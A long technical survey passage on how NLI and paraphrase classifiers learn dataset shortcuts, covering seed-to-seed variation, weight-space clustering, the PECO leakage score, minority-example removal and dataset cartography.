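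One method for deleting a cue from a model's hidden vectors finds the direction that a probe uses to detect the cue, removes it, and repeats the process with a new probe. This can also delete information correlated with the cue, so a fall in accuracy afterwards doesn't prove that the model was using the cue. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on an MNLI model that they had trained to ignore negation, by using only examples with the same value for that cue. Removing "negation" should have left the model's accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data, because the method had also deleted information about contradiction.

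The same problem could affect the compression scores, since overlap is correlated with entailment. Mendelson and Belinkov report similar trends when they probed the examples of each label separately, so this correlation probably doesn't fully explain their result.

Changing a model's internal values and observing its output gives more direct evidence. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this with GPT-2 in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained the model to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones, about 0.3% of the training set in total. Putting the name from the negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

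To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced each component's output, one at a time, with the output it produced when the same review contained a neutral name. A few attention heads in the later layers had the largest effect on the prediction, and they relied mainly on information about the name from the feed-forward part of the first layer. As a check, the researchers took reviews with a neutral name and copied in only the values that these components had computed for the "negative" name. This reproduced 11 of the 19.5 points by which that name lowered accuracy on positive reviews.

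### Identical training, different shortcuts

The studies above examine one model or a few training runs, but runs can differ widely. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed.

On ordinary MNLI data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels. On the HANS lexical-overlap pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks these pairs down by type, with accuracy in percent.

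| Type of pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Premise with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Premise with a relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Premise with "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Scores on the other two heuristics varied less, from 1% to 14% for subsequences and from 3% to 24% for constituents. The HANS score from a single run is therefore a poor guide to BERT in general. The first published result for lexical overlap, 16%, came from one run and lies well within the range for that heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, so chance determines which one a run reaches.

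### Clustering models by their weights

Juneja and colleagues clustered the 100 models by their weights to test whether these solutions form groups. Their clusters contain whole models, not examples grouped by hidden representation, so they do not show which texts a model treats alike.

The method starts by mixing the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, in different proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B.

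As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from model B to model A. At steps of 0.1, Juneja and colleagues measured its loss *L* on 512 validation examples. If the loss along the way rises above what the two ends would suggest, there is a barrier between the models. Its height is the maximum over α of

*L*(θ(α)) − [α*L*(θ_A) + (1 − α)*L*(θ_B)].

Barrier height can miss a bump between two dips. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along the path is 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.50. The loss never rises above the straight line between the ends, so the barrier height is zero, even though the loss rises by 0.10 and falls again between the second and fourth points. The *convexity gap* is the greatest barrier height on any part of the path, here 0.10. Two models with a small convexity gap lie in the same "basin", a region of weights with low loss and no substantial barrier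 inside it.

With 100 models, there are 4,950 pairs, each with a convexity gap. K-means needs coordinates rather than pairwise distances, so Juneja and colleagues used *spectral clustering*. This method treats the models as a network in which a smaller gap means a stronger link, computes a few coordinates that place strongly linked models close together, and groups the models by those coordinates.

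The MNLI models formed two groups, of 88 and 12 models. The larger group averaged 30.1% on the non-entailed HANS pairs for lexical overlap, and the smaller one 9.6%. The models that ignored word order were in the smaller group. Those in the larger group were more sensitive to sentence structure but tended to rely on the constituent heuristic. Models that avoided this heuristic tended to be in the smaller group, apparently because they had not learned to recognise grammatical units. The clustering used only MNLI data, so it separated the two strategies without a challenge set.

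The groups also differed slightly in accuracy on MNLI (84.4% and 83.9%), so the grouping might partly reflect the models' general quality. Juneja and colleagues reply that models that scored better on the constituent pairs tended to score worse on MNLI, which a difference in general quality would not explain.

They also fine-tuned 100 models on QQP and again found distinct groups. A model's group predicted its F1 score on PAWS, but the group averages were close, at 43.6% and 42.4%. Both groups failed on PAWS, since a model that always answered "duplicate" would score about 44%. The groups differed more clearly on QQP itself, scoring 87.9% and 87.2% with very little variation within each group. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS may not capture the real difference between them.

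Clustering the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning showed that some models near the boundary moved from the weaker group to the stronger one, while models near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. A model's early position may therefore help predict its final strategy. However, these runs lasted only three epochs, and Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on HANS kept improving until about the tenth.

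RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI formed no clear groups and did better on HANS. The groups also largely disappeared for BERT when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier head alone before fine-tuning the whole model. The head's random starting weights therefore probably help determine which basin a run enters.

### Linking the weights to the layers

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where such models differ. They took the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 runs, as measured on the lexical overlap pairs of HANS. They then joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, without further training, and tested the combination on MNLI.

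Joining two models at an early layer barely lowered accuracy. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, joining a good model to a bad one lowered accuracy sharply, while joining two models from the same group still had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to share most of their processing and differ mainly in the last quarter of their layers. This agrees with the probing results for BERT-large, where the scores on MNLI and HANS separated at layer 20 of 24.

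Delbari and Pilehvar attribute the variation between runs to the classifier head instead. They compared two BERT models that scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS, and found that a new linear classifier separated the HANS classes about equally well in both (95.5% and 95.0%). The two findings are compatible if the late layers of different models contain the same information but arrange it differently. In that case, the head alone would not fully explain the variation, because training adjusts it together with those layers.

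Barriers between runs do not always appear. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped by at most 0.7 points along the line between two runs of a fine-tuned encoder, though it tested only two pairs.

Larger models may agree more on ordinary text and still differ on harder tests. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word predictions of larger models became more similar again late in pretraining, while those of smaller ones did not. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), fine-tuned language models had to combine two facts they had learned separately. Depending on the pretraining seed, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for models with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% for models with 410 million. Training two weak models to imitate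 the late-layer representations of stronger ones raised their accuracy from 28% and 37% to about 50%, so much of the difference between seeds lay in those representations.

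## Clustering single sentences to find leaked labels

A hypothesis-only classifier measures how often a label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, but it does not group hypotheses that share a cue. Clustering can do this. If a model is given only the hypotheses, and its hidden representations of many with the same label are close together, those hypotheses probably share a cue. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced progressive evaluation of cluster outliers, a method that finds such groups and computes one score for the whole dataset.

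They call the problem *single-sentence label leakage* because it can affect either sentence. In most NLI datasets, people wrote hypotheses for existing premises, so the hypotheses are the sentences to test. In FEVER-NLI, a fact-checking dataset, people wrote the sentences used as premises.

### From sentence pairs to clusters

PECO starts with a model fine-tuned on full sentence pairs. For the English datasets, Saxon and colleagues used RoBERTa-large. They gave the model each test hypothesis without its premise and kept the last vector before the linear classifier, which has 1,024 numbers. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 30 directions along which the vectors vary most, reduced each vector to its positions along those directions, and sorted the hypotheses into 50 clusters with k-means. Neither PCA nor k-means uses the labels, which PECO counts in each cluster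 afterwards.

In a dataset without leakage, the hypothesis alone carries no information about the label. The clusters depend only on the hypotheses, so each cluster should have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, apart from chance variation. If the three labels are equally common, a cluster in which 80% of the hypotheses are contradictions suggests leakage.

Saxon and colleagues trained on pairs and tested on single sentences because they wanted to detect only the cues that matter to a normal NLI model. A model trained only on hypotheses has to learn whatever cues it can find, while a model that is also given the premise may not use some of them. Their method therefore comes closer to this goal than hypothesis-only accuracy does, but it still doesn't show that the model uses a cue when the premise is present. As with the debiased BERT models, a cue can be easy to find in the vectors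 of a model that relies on it less.

### From clusters to a score

The divergence of cluster *i* measures how far its labels differ from those of the whole dataset:

*s*ᵢ = (1/3) × Σⱼ [P(label *j*) − P(label *j* | cluster *i*)]².

Suppose the three labels are equally common overall, but a cluster has 80% contradictions, 10% entailments and 10% neutral hypotheses. Its divergence is (0.467² + 0.233² + 0.233²) / 3, or about 0.109. A cluster with only one label has a divergence of about 0.222, and one split equally among the three labels has a divergence of zero.

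PECO does not depend on a single cut-off. For every threshold *t*, it takes the share of clusters whose divergence is above *t*, and the score is the area under the resulting curve:

PECO = 100 × ∫ (share of clusters with *s*ᵢ > *t*) d*t*,

where *t* runs from the lowest divergence to the highest. This area equals the average divergence minus the lowest one. For example, four clusters with divergences of 0, 0.01, 0.109 and 0.222 have an average of 0.085, so the score is 8.5.

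The formula fails when leakage is complete. If every cluster contained only one label, all the divergences would be equal and the score would be zero. Measuring the area from *t* = 0 would fix this.

The published scores also can't come from this formula. With equally common labels, it allows a score of at most about 22, but one score in the paper's appendix is 68.2. The appendix scores for ten clusters are all multiples of 0.5, and none is below 5.0. Counting clusters at thresholds of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on would produce this pattern, because almost every cluster exceeds the first threshold. If the calculation also left out the factor of 1/3, the highest possible score would be 70, which is consistent with the 68.2.

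This reconstruction is a guess, but it would also explain the threshold of 0.2 above which Saxon and colleagues mark clusters as biased in a plot. With the printed formula, a cluster would reach 0.2 only if about 97% of its hypotheses had the same label. Without the factor of 1/3, about 70% would be enough, so anyone who reuses the threshold should check the scale first. In the results, a score of 5.0, not zero, means that PECO found almost nothing.

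### Results for ten datasets

For each dataset, Saxon and colleagues trained one model on full pairs and another on single sentences. For XNLI, they trained the models on English MNLI instead. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent and the PECO score. "One sentence" is the hypothesis, except for FEVER-NLI, where it is the premise. Always choosing the most common label would give an accuracy of 33 to 37%, except on SICK, where it would give 56%.

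| Dataset | Full pairs | One sentence | PECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.6 | 71.6 | 14.0 |
| MNLI, new genres | 88.7 | 60.9 | 7.5 |
| XNLI (translated) | 73.7 | 55.0 | 9.0 |
| OCNLI (Chinese) | 71.8 | 61.5 | 17.9 |
| FEVER-NLI | 74.7 | 63.5 | 14.3 |
| SICK (existing sentences) | 87.8 | 60.0 | 13.9 |
| ANLI, all three rounds | 54.0 | 48.2 | 5.5 |
| Counterfactually revised SNLI | 84.7 | 39.0 | 5.4 |
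| "Debiased" SNLI | 95.6 | 65.3 | 8.3 |
| "Debiased" MNLI | 96.9 | 57.1 | 6.8 |

In SNLI, hypotheses with the same label fill large continuous regions, while the counterfactually revised version, in which the same hypothesis occurs with different labels, has few such regions, as expected. Kaushik and colleagues had already found that a hypothesis-only model trained only on revised pairs scored 34.2% on them, no better than the 34.6% from always predicting the most common label.

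OCNLI has the highest score. Its annotators wrote in Chinese, so leakage is not limited to English. They also followed a procedure meant to produce harder pairs than MNLI's, so asking for difficult examples does not prevent leakage.

On ANLI, the PECO score is close to the minimum, yet the hypothesis-only model was right 48.2% of the time. One explanation is that this model learned cues that the full-pair model doesn't use. To test whether the two models rely on the same words, Saxon and colleagues measured how strongly each token affected each model's output, then compared the two patterns with a similarity score on which 1 means identical. ANLI scored 0.28, the lowest of all the datasets, and SNLI scored 0.64. In ANLI's third round, the two models were almost equally accurate (48.1% and 49.8%), but on about a fifth of the test pairs, only the hypothesis-only model was right. The full-pair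 model may therefore not be using the leaked cues, even when its accuracy is similar to the hypothesis-only model's.

The two measures disagree in the opposite direction on SICK. Its annotators only labelled pairs of existing sentences, and the hypothesis-only model scored just four points higher than always guessing the most common label, but SICK's PECO score is almost the same as SNLI's.

### Leakage that survives translation

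XNLI consists of MNLI-style test pairs that people translated from English into 14 other languages. Saxon and colleagues trained a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on English MNLI hypotheses and tested it on the translated ones. It scored 21.7 points higher than always guessing the most common label would, compared with about 24 points for the English model on MNLI. The English words that gave away labels in training do not appear in the test data, so they conclude that the leakage is partly semantic, coming from what people chose to say as well as how they worded it.

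"Semantic" may mean something simple here. A multilingual model represents "never" and its French equivalent "jamais" similarly, so it can recognise a translated negation as easily as an English one. Hypothesis length may also survive translation. The result shows that the cues don't depend on English word forms, but it doesn't distinguish translated give-away words from subtler writing habits, such as describing an activity incompatible with the premise's.

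*AmericasNLI* (2021), a similar dataset in Indigenous languages of the Americas, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Hypothesis-only models beat chance on average in all but one of the training set-ups, with a best result of 44.2%.

Translation can also make leakage look worse than it is. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) points out that translating the premise and hypothesis separately can reduce the number of words they share, which affects models sensitive to that overlap. This could lower full-pair accuracy without changing how much the hypothesis reveals about the label. The hypothesis-only model reached 75% of the full-pair model's accuracy on XNLI and 69% on MNLI's new genres, but the higher figure on XNLI may partly reflect a weaker full-pair model.

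### Datasets meant to be free of leakage

The "debiased" datasets in the table come from *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022). Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write new NLI pairs and kept those that a RoBERTa model classified with high confidence. They then rejected pairs with a cue strongly linked to the label, as measured by the *z*-statistic of Gardner and colleagues. The cues included single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT model. At first, this filter would have rejected about 85% of the pairs generated from SNLI because GPT-2 had learned the dataset's cues, so they also trained GPT-2 to avoid them.

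A hypothesis-only model still reached 65.3% on the debiased SNLI. Saxon and colleagues suggest that the generation process introduced new cues, but original SNLI pairs left in the dataset may explain part of the result more simply. Wu and colleagues released several versions, and the size that Saxon and colleagues list, 1.14 million pairs, matches one that keeps all 549,367 original pairs and filters only the generated ones. If the model was right on 71.6% of the original pairs, as on ordinary SNLI, it must have been right on about 59% of the generated pairs. The generated pairs would then leak labels less than the original ones, though still a good deal.

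The debiased data did help models somewhat. BERT's accuracy on SNLI's hard subset rose from 80.3% to 81.8% with the version that keeps the original pairs, and to 82.8% with a version that filters the original pairs too. Training on a dataset can therefore reduce a model's reliance on cues even if the dataset still contains many of them.

Without such filtering, language models can produce more leakage than crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as SNLI's workers. BERT models trained only on these hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set of about 134,000 pairs, mostly in hypotheses that contradict the premise. A simple classifier that used only ten words scored above 60%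 on each of the three generated datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Some of these cues resemble those left by SNLI's human writers. A BERT model trained on SNLI's hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new hypotheses from SNLI (72%). Other cues may come from the prompt, since Mistral began many entailments with "There", the first word of the entailment example in SNLI's instructions.

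Newer datasets often report a hypothesis-only test, but it can be too easy to pass. *SEA-NLI* reports F1 scores of 21 to 29% for two instruction-tuned models with 27 billion parameters that were given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. If these models had not been trained on the dataset, they could not have learned its cues. A model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would also get a low F1 score, even if many hypotheses leaked their labels. Training a classifier on the hypotheses, as Saxon and colleagues did, is a stricter test.

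*Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies the same kind of check outside NLI, to benchmarks that test whether language models can recognise true answers. It uses six surface features computed from the answer alone, so if they predict which answers are true, the way the answers are written must leak the label.

### How reliable the PECO score is

Saxon and colleagues validate PECO by comparing it with *recovered accuracy*, which is single-sentence accuracy divided by full-pair accuracy. For SNLI this is 71.6/90.6, or 79%. Across 17 combinations of test set and sentence, the two measures have a correlation of 0.64. The paper's discussion section reports the correlation as 35.8, presumably meaning 0.358, but the published scores produce 0.64.

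However, the 17 combinations are not independent, because they include ANLI as a whole and each of its three rounds, two versions of MNLI's test data, and several datasets derived from SNLI or MNLI. With one combination for each of the ten datasets, the correlation is 0.52. Two unrelated measures would have a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight. Recovered accuracy is also an imperfect standard, because it rises when the full-pair model does badly. ANLI's third round has a recovered accuracy of 97%, mainly because the full-pair model was right only half the time. The correlation across the ten datasets is only 0.34 if the standard is instead how much single-sentence accuracy exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

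The number of clusters matters even more. The table shows scores from the paper's appendix, calculated without PCA.

| Dataset | 10 clusters | 25 clusters | 50 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8.5 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Revised SNLI | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| ANLI, first round | 5.5 | 17.2 | 37.8 | 68.2 |

With 10 or 25 clusters, the revised SNLI looks free of leakage, but with 50 or 100 it looks worse than the original. The most likely reason is chance. In a dataset without leakage and with equally common labels, a cluster of *n* hypotheses has an expected divergence of 0.222/*n*. This is about 0.001 for 200 hypotheses and 0.011 for 20, while a cluster with a single hypothesis always has the maximum, 0.222. SNLI has 10,000 test pairs, so 100 clusters hold 100 hypotheses each on average. ANLI's first round has 1,000 test pairs, so they hold ten each on average.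 K-means also often puts a few unusual points in tiny clusters.

Saxon and colleagues recognise that small test sets are sensitive to the number of clusters and recommend adjusting it to the size of the dataset. But it is unclear which settings produced their main results. The main text gives 50 clusters and 30 principal components, the appendix gives 30 clusters and 50 components, and a table caption gives different numbers of clusters for different datasets. A useful control would be to shuffle the labels many times, recompute the score each time, and report how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. This would show how much of a score is due to chance at any cluster size.

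Saxon and colleagues found that PCA had little effect for a given number of clusters, which is true for most of the datasets but not for ANLI. With 50 clusters, the score for all three ANLI rounds together was 25.2 without PCA, 8.9 with 50 components and 7.0 with 100.

The clusters themselves may be more useful than the score. Dataset cartography, which rates each example by how a model's predictions for it change during training, can also find easy examples, but an example may be easy for reasons other than leakage. PECO removes the premise, so a large cluster dominated by one label is more direct evidence of a problem in the hypotheses. Someone still has to read those hypotheses to identify the cue they share.

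PECO also needs examples that the model did not see in training. To check a training set, one would have to split it into parts and, for each part, train a model on the others and cluster the part left out. Wu and colleagues had released only training data, so Saxon and colleagues set aside a random sample of it for testing. They note that the random split may have affected the results.

Saxon and colleagues suggest a repair that doesn't require identifying the cue. Annotators could take the hypotheses from a cluster dominated by one label and write new premises that give them the other labels. If most hypotheses in the cluster were contradictions, for example, annotators would add entailment and neutral pairs that use the same hypotheses.

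## Clustering sentence pairs to find examples that break the pattern

Some cues, such as word overlap, depend on both sentences in a pair. PECO cannot detect them because it clusters single sentences, but clustering the vectors of whole pairs can. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, used such clusters to find minority examples, whose labels differ from the most common label in their cluster. They removed these examples from the training set and tested models only on minority examples.

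This strengthens the spurious correlations in the training data, while most remedies try to weaken them. Reif and Schwartz argue that partial balancing leaves subtle cues in place and makes them harder to find, so nobody can tell whether a model has learned to ignore them. They propose the amplified version as an additional test and advise against collecting biased data on purpose.

### From clusters to minority examples

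The method starts with RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on the task. It clusters the model's [CLS] vectors for the training pairs and finds the most common label in each cluster, called the majority label. Pairs with a different label from their cluster's majority are minority examples. The method assigns each test pair to the cluster of the training pair with the nearest vector, then compares the test pair's label with that cluster's majority label.

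Suppose a cluster holds 1,000 question pairs, of which 850 are duplicates. The other 150 are minority examples. Someone who read the cluster might find that most of its pairs share nearly all their words. A test pair whose nearest neighbour is in this cluster counts as a minority example if it is not a duplicate. In a cluster of mostly non-duplicates, the duplicates would be the minority examples. The method therefore doesn't require anyone to name a cue, and it can find minority examples with any label.

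Removing the 150 non-duplicates leaves only duplicates in the cluster, so a rule that labels every pair in it "duplicate" goes from 85% to 100% accuracy.

This procedure marked 21% of MNLI's training pairs and 18% of QQP's as minority examples. It would have marked more than 40% of the pairs in ANLI and WANLI, so for those datasets Reif and Schwartz counted only the pairs with the least common label in each cluster as minority examples.

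### Clusters that repeat the labels

Ordinary clustering finds few minority examples because fine-tuning separates the vectors by label. A well-trained model has also fitted many of the minority examples in its training set, so their vectors probably lie near others with the same label. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, clusters from k-means and Ward's method contained less than 5% minority examples on average. Only one cluster in ten had more than 10%.

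Clusters with only one label can still show differences within a class. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) found that, in a model that classified hair colour in photos, k-means tended to group people by attributes such as age or having a beard. But single-label clusters contain no counterexamples to remove.

Reif and Schwartz used DeepCluster, a method for training image models without labels that Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues introduced in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018). It clusters a network's vectors, trains the network to predict each image's cluster number as if it were a label (a "pseudo-label"), and repeats both steps. Caron and colleagues got the best results with 10,000 clusters, although their images came from 1,000 classes.

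For text, Reif and Schwartz ran one round. They took the [CLS] vectors from the eleventh of the fine-tuned model's twelve layers and used Ward's method to sort them into 1,500 groups. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model for one epoch to predict the group numbers, and sorted its vectors into 10 final clusters. The average share of minority examples on SST-2 rose to 15%, and six of the ten clusters had more than 10%.

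A likely reason is that there are 1,500 groups but only two task labels, so the fresh model has to learn many distinctions besides the label. It still gets some information about the labels because the groups come from a model trained on them.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in another way. It computes the average vector of each class and flags examples that are closer to another class's average than to their own. It does this on validation data, which the model was not trained on.

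Their analysis shows when this works. In a simplified two-class model like that of Puli and colleagues, the spurious feature is *B* times as large as the genuine one and agrees with the label with probability ρ. A minority example is closer to the wrong class's average if

*B*²(2ρ − 1) > 1.

If the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, *B* must be above about 1.12. The method can therefore miss weaker cues, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When they used the flagged examples to correct BERT's vectors and retrain its classifier, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group the model handles worst) rose from 68.1% to 73.1% on MNLI and from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments.

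### Training without the minority examples

Reif and Schwartz trained RoBERTa-large on all the data, on the data without minority examples, and, as a control, on a random subset of the same size. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The PAWS pairs come from the Wikipedia part of that dataset.

| Test examples | All data | Random subset | Without minority examples |
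|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, minority examples | 71.9 | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| HANS, non-entailed pairs | 56.5 | 55.7 | 2.9 |
| QQP, minority examples | 73.5 | 71.8 | 31.3 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 17.7 | 13.4 | 4.9 |

The random control shows that having less data explains little of the decline, except on PAWS, where it explains about a third. QQP has only two labels, so an accuracy of 31.3% means the model chose the cluster's majority label for 68.7% of the minority examples. DeBERTa-large's accuracy on QQP fell similarly, from 77.6% to 36.8%, although the clusters came from RoBERTa-base.

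The drop on minority examples does not show how much a normally trained model relies on the clusters' patterns. Removing the minority examples leaves every training example in a cluster with the same label, so a model might learn to use the clusters even if they reflected something harmless, such as the topic. The random subset does not test for this, because it keeps most of the minority examples. A better control would group the training pairs by topic and remove the minority examples from those groups.

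The HANS result is more convincing, because nobody used HANS or a measure of word overlap to form the clusters. Accuracy on its entailed pairs stayed at 99.8%, while accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell almost to zero. The removed examples must therefore have included many that had kept the model from relying on overlap. Tu and colleagues had produced a similar effect by deleting high-overlap counterexamples, but they had to know the cue in advance.

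The minority examples also test a wider range of errors than HANS or PAWS, where the difficult pairs mostly have one label. On QQP, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 27.9% on minority examples that were duplicates and from 69.9% to 33.0% on non-duplicates. On MNLI, it fell by 27 points for neutral pairs, 20 for contradictions and 6 for entailments.

Reif and Schwartz then returned some of the minority examples to the training set. Restoring 20% of them (on MNLI, about 16,600 pairs, or 4% of the original training set) recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so collecting a few counterexamples seems worthwhile. Further additions helped much less, and even restoring 70% did not bring accuracy back to its original level.

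Two debiasing methods hardly helped when Reif and Schwartz applied them to the training data without minority examples. One uses a weak model, trained on only 2,000 MNLI pairs or 500 QQP pairs, to identify examples that a model can solve with shortcuts, and gives those examples less weight. It raised accuracy on the minority examples from 50.5% to 50.7% on MNLI and from 31.3% to 33.1% on QQP. The other method trains only on the third of the examples whose predictions vary most during training, and it reached 51.4% on MNLI and 32.5% on QQP. Both methods give more influence to useful examples already in the training set, and here most of the counterexamples were missing.

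Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) instead kept whole clusters out of the training set in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*. They ran k-means on the [CLS] vectors of models fine-tuned to detect hate speech, and kept the mix of labels the same in the training and test sets. On Reddit comments, the F1 score for hate speech was about 82% with a random split but mostly below 25% when the test set came from a single region of the vector space. In a similar experiment on Twitter and Gab posts, models trained this way still did about as well as usual on separate, randomly chosen test data, so they had learned the task.

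Clusters can reveal a weakness without making its cause clear. Here, no surface feature explained the difficulty in both datasets. On Reddit, the drop was larger when the training set lacked certain categories of hateful keywords (a correlation of 0.47). On the other dataset, it was larger when the training and test sets shared fewer words (−0.51).

### Dataset cartography and partial inputs

Reif and Schwartz compared their clusters with two other ways to choose the examples to remove. One is dataset cartography, which uses a model's predictions during training (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Cartography*). It records the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label after each epoch. The average of these probabilities is the example's *confidence*, and their standard deviation is its *variability*. For probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 after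 five epochs, the confidence is 0.6 and the variability is 0.29.

Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", those low in both are "hard to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". Reif and Schwartz removed the examples with the lowest confidence. In their other comparison, they applied the same measure to a *partial-input model*, which received only the hypothesis or, on QQP, only the first question. They removed the same number of training examples with each method and tested each model on the test examples that the same method had selected. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy in percent.

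| Method | MNLI, all data | MNLI, after removal | QQP, all data | QQP, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset cartography | 59.9 | 51.7 | 59.4 | 49.0 |
| Partial input | 79.7 | 68.2 | 78.6 | 60.3 |
| Clusters | 71.9 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 31.3 |

Removing minority examples lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4 points across the four datasets with cartography, 16.2 with partial inputs and 32.5 with clusters. Cartography selects test examples that a model predicts badly, so accuracy on them is already low and has less room to fall. Many of these examples may also be difficult or mislabelled and have little to do with shortcuts. A partial-input model can find examples that contradict the cues in one sentence, but it cannot detect overlap between two. Clusters of pairs can reflect both kinds of cue, which may be why removing their minority examples has the largest effect.

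Low confidence and high variability are useful for different purposes. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on only the most ambiguous third of MNLI, meaning the examples with the highest variability. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed (90.1%, compared with 90.2% for the full dataset), and accuracy on a separate set of NLI examples rose from 65.0% to 66.9%. Easy examples still mattered on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Models trained only on the most ambiguous 17% or less did no better than chance, but replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy examples made training work.

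These gains may not carry over to large language models. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Choosing training examples by confidence, variability or three other measures of difficulty often worked no better than choosing them at random. When they clustered the examples' vectors, the difficult subsets over-represented some clusters and under-represented others, and less representative subsets tended to give lower accuracy. But they tested the models on ordinary validation data, so their results do not rule out a benefit on challenge sets.

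### Clustering examples by how a model learns them

Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard is this Test Set?*, divided existing test sets by difficulty, based on how models learned each example during training. To record this, they trained one RoBERTa model on the test pairs and another on the test hypotheses alone, for five epochs each. They used separate models for the actual evaluation.

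Each example received four measures from each model: confidence, variability, the share of epochs in which the model was right, and the average margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Cosma and colleagues then used these eight numbers to group the examples into three clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which allows clusters to differ in shape and spread more than k-means does. They called the clusters easy, ambiguous and hard, in order of average confidence. The table shows the accuracy in percent of RoBERTa models trained on the normal training data.

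| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | Hard, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 97 | 89 | 56 | 38 |
| MNLI | 94 | 75 | 53 | 39 |
| FEVER | 95 | 88 | 29 | 16 |

The hard cluster contained 12% of SNLI, 10% of MNLI and 25% of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In the easy clusters, overlap was associated with entailment, and negation with contradiction. Cosma and colleagues found little or no significant difference between the labels in the hard clusters of SNLI and MNLI. This is partly to be expected because the hard clusters are smaller. SNLI's has 1,210 pairs, while its easy cluster has 6,889. Comparing the sizes of the differences would be more informative than comparing their significance.

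The division also depends on the model more than Cosma and colleagues suggest. RoBERTa scored 75% on MNLI's hard cluster when they used DeBERTa to form the clusters, compared with 54% when they used RoBERTa. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored higher on DeBERTa's ambiguous cluster (98%) than on its easy one (95%).

Some of the labels are doubtful. One hard SNLI pair has the premise "A car is loaded with items on the top" and the hypothesis "The car is a convertible". Its label is contradiction, but the model's prediction, neutral, seems at least as reasonable. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify mislabelled examples.

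### Are the minority examples mislabelled?

A wrong label can also make an example differ from the rest of its cluster. An independent reviewer disagreed with 16.5% of the labels in a sample from QQP. A similar share of QQP's training pairs were minority examples in their clusters, so label errors could in principle account for many of them. Reif and Schwartz did not have people recheck these labels.

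Swayamdipta and colleagues checked examples with low confidence for labelling errors. They trained a simple classifier to recognise labels that they had deliberately made wrong, then applied it to the original data. It flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 training pairs, or 3%. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. The error rate is probably lower in the groups that Reif and Schwartz removed, because those groups are much larger.

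Their results also suggest that most minority examples are labeled correctly. A model trained on all the data predicted the recorded label for over 70% of the minority test examples on both MNLI and QQP, which would be unlikely if most of those labels were random mistakes. If the minority labels were mostly wrong, removing those examples from training should also have improved performance on HANS, whose labels follow from its templates, but accuracy on the non-entailed pairs collapsed. The labels of the minority entailments in MNLI are more doubtful. The model trained on all the data got only 51.4% of them right, and removing minority examples from training lowered this by only 6 points.

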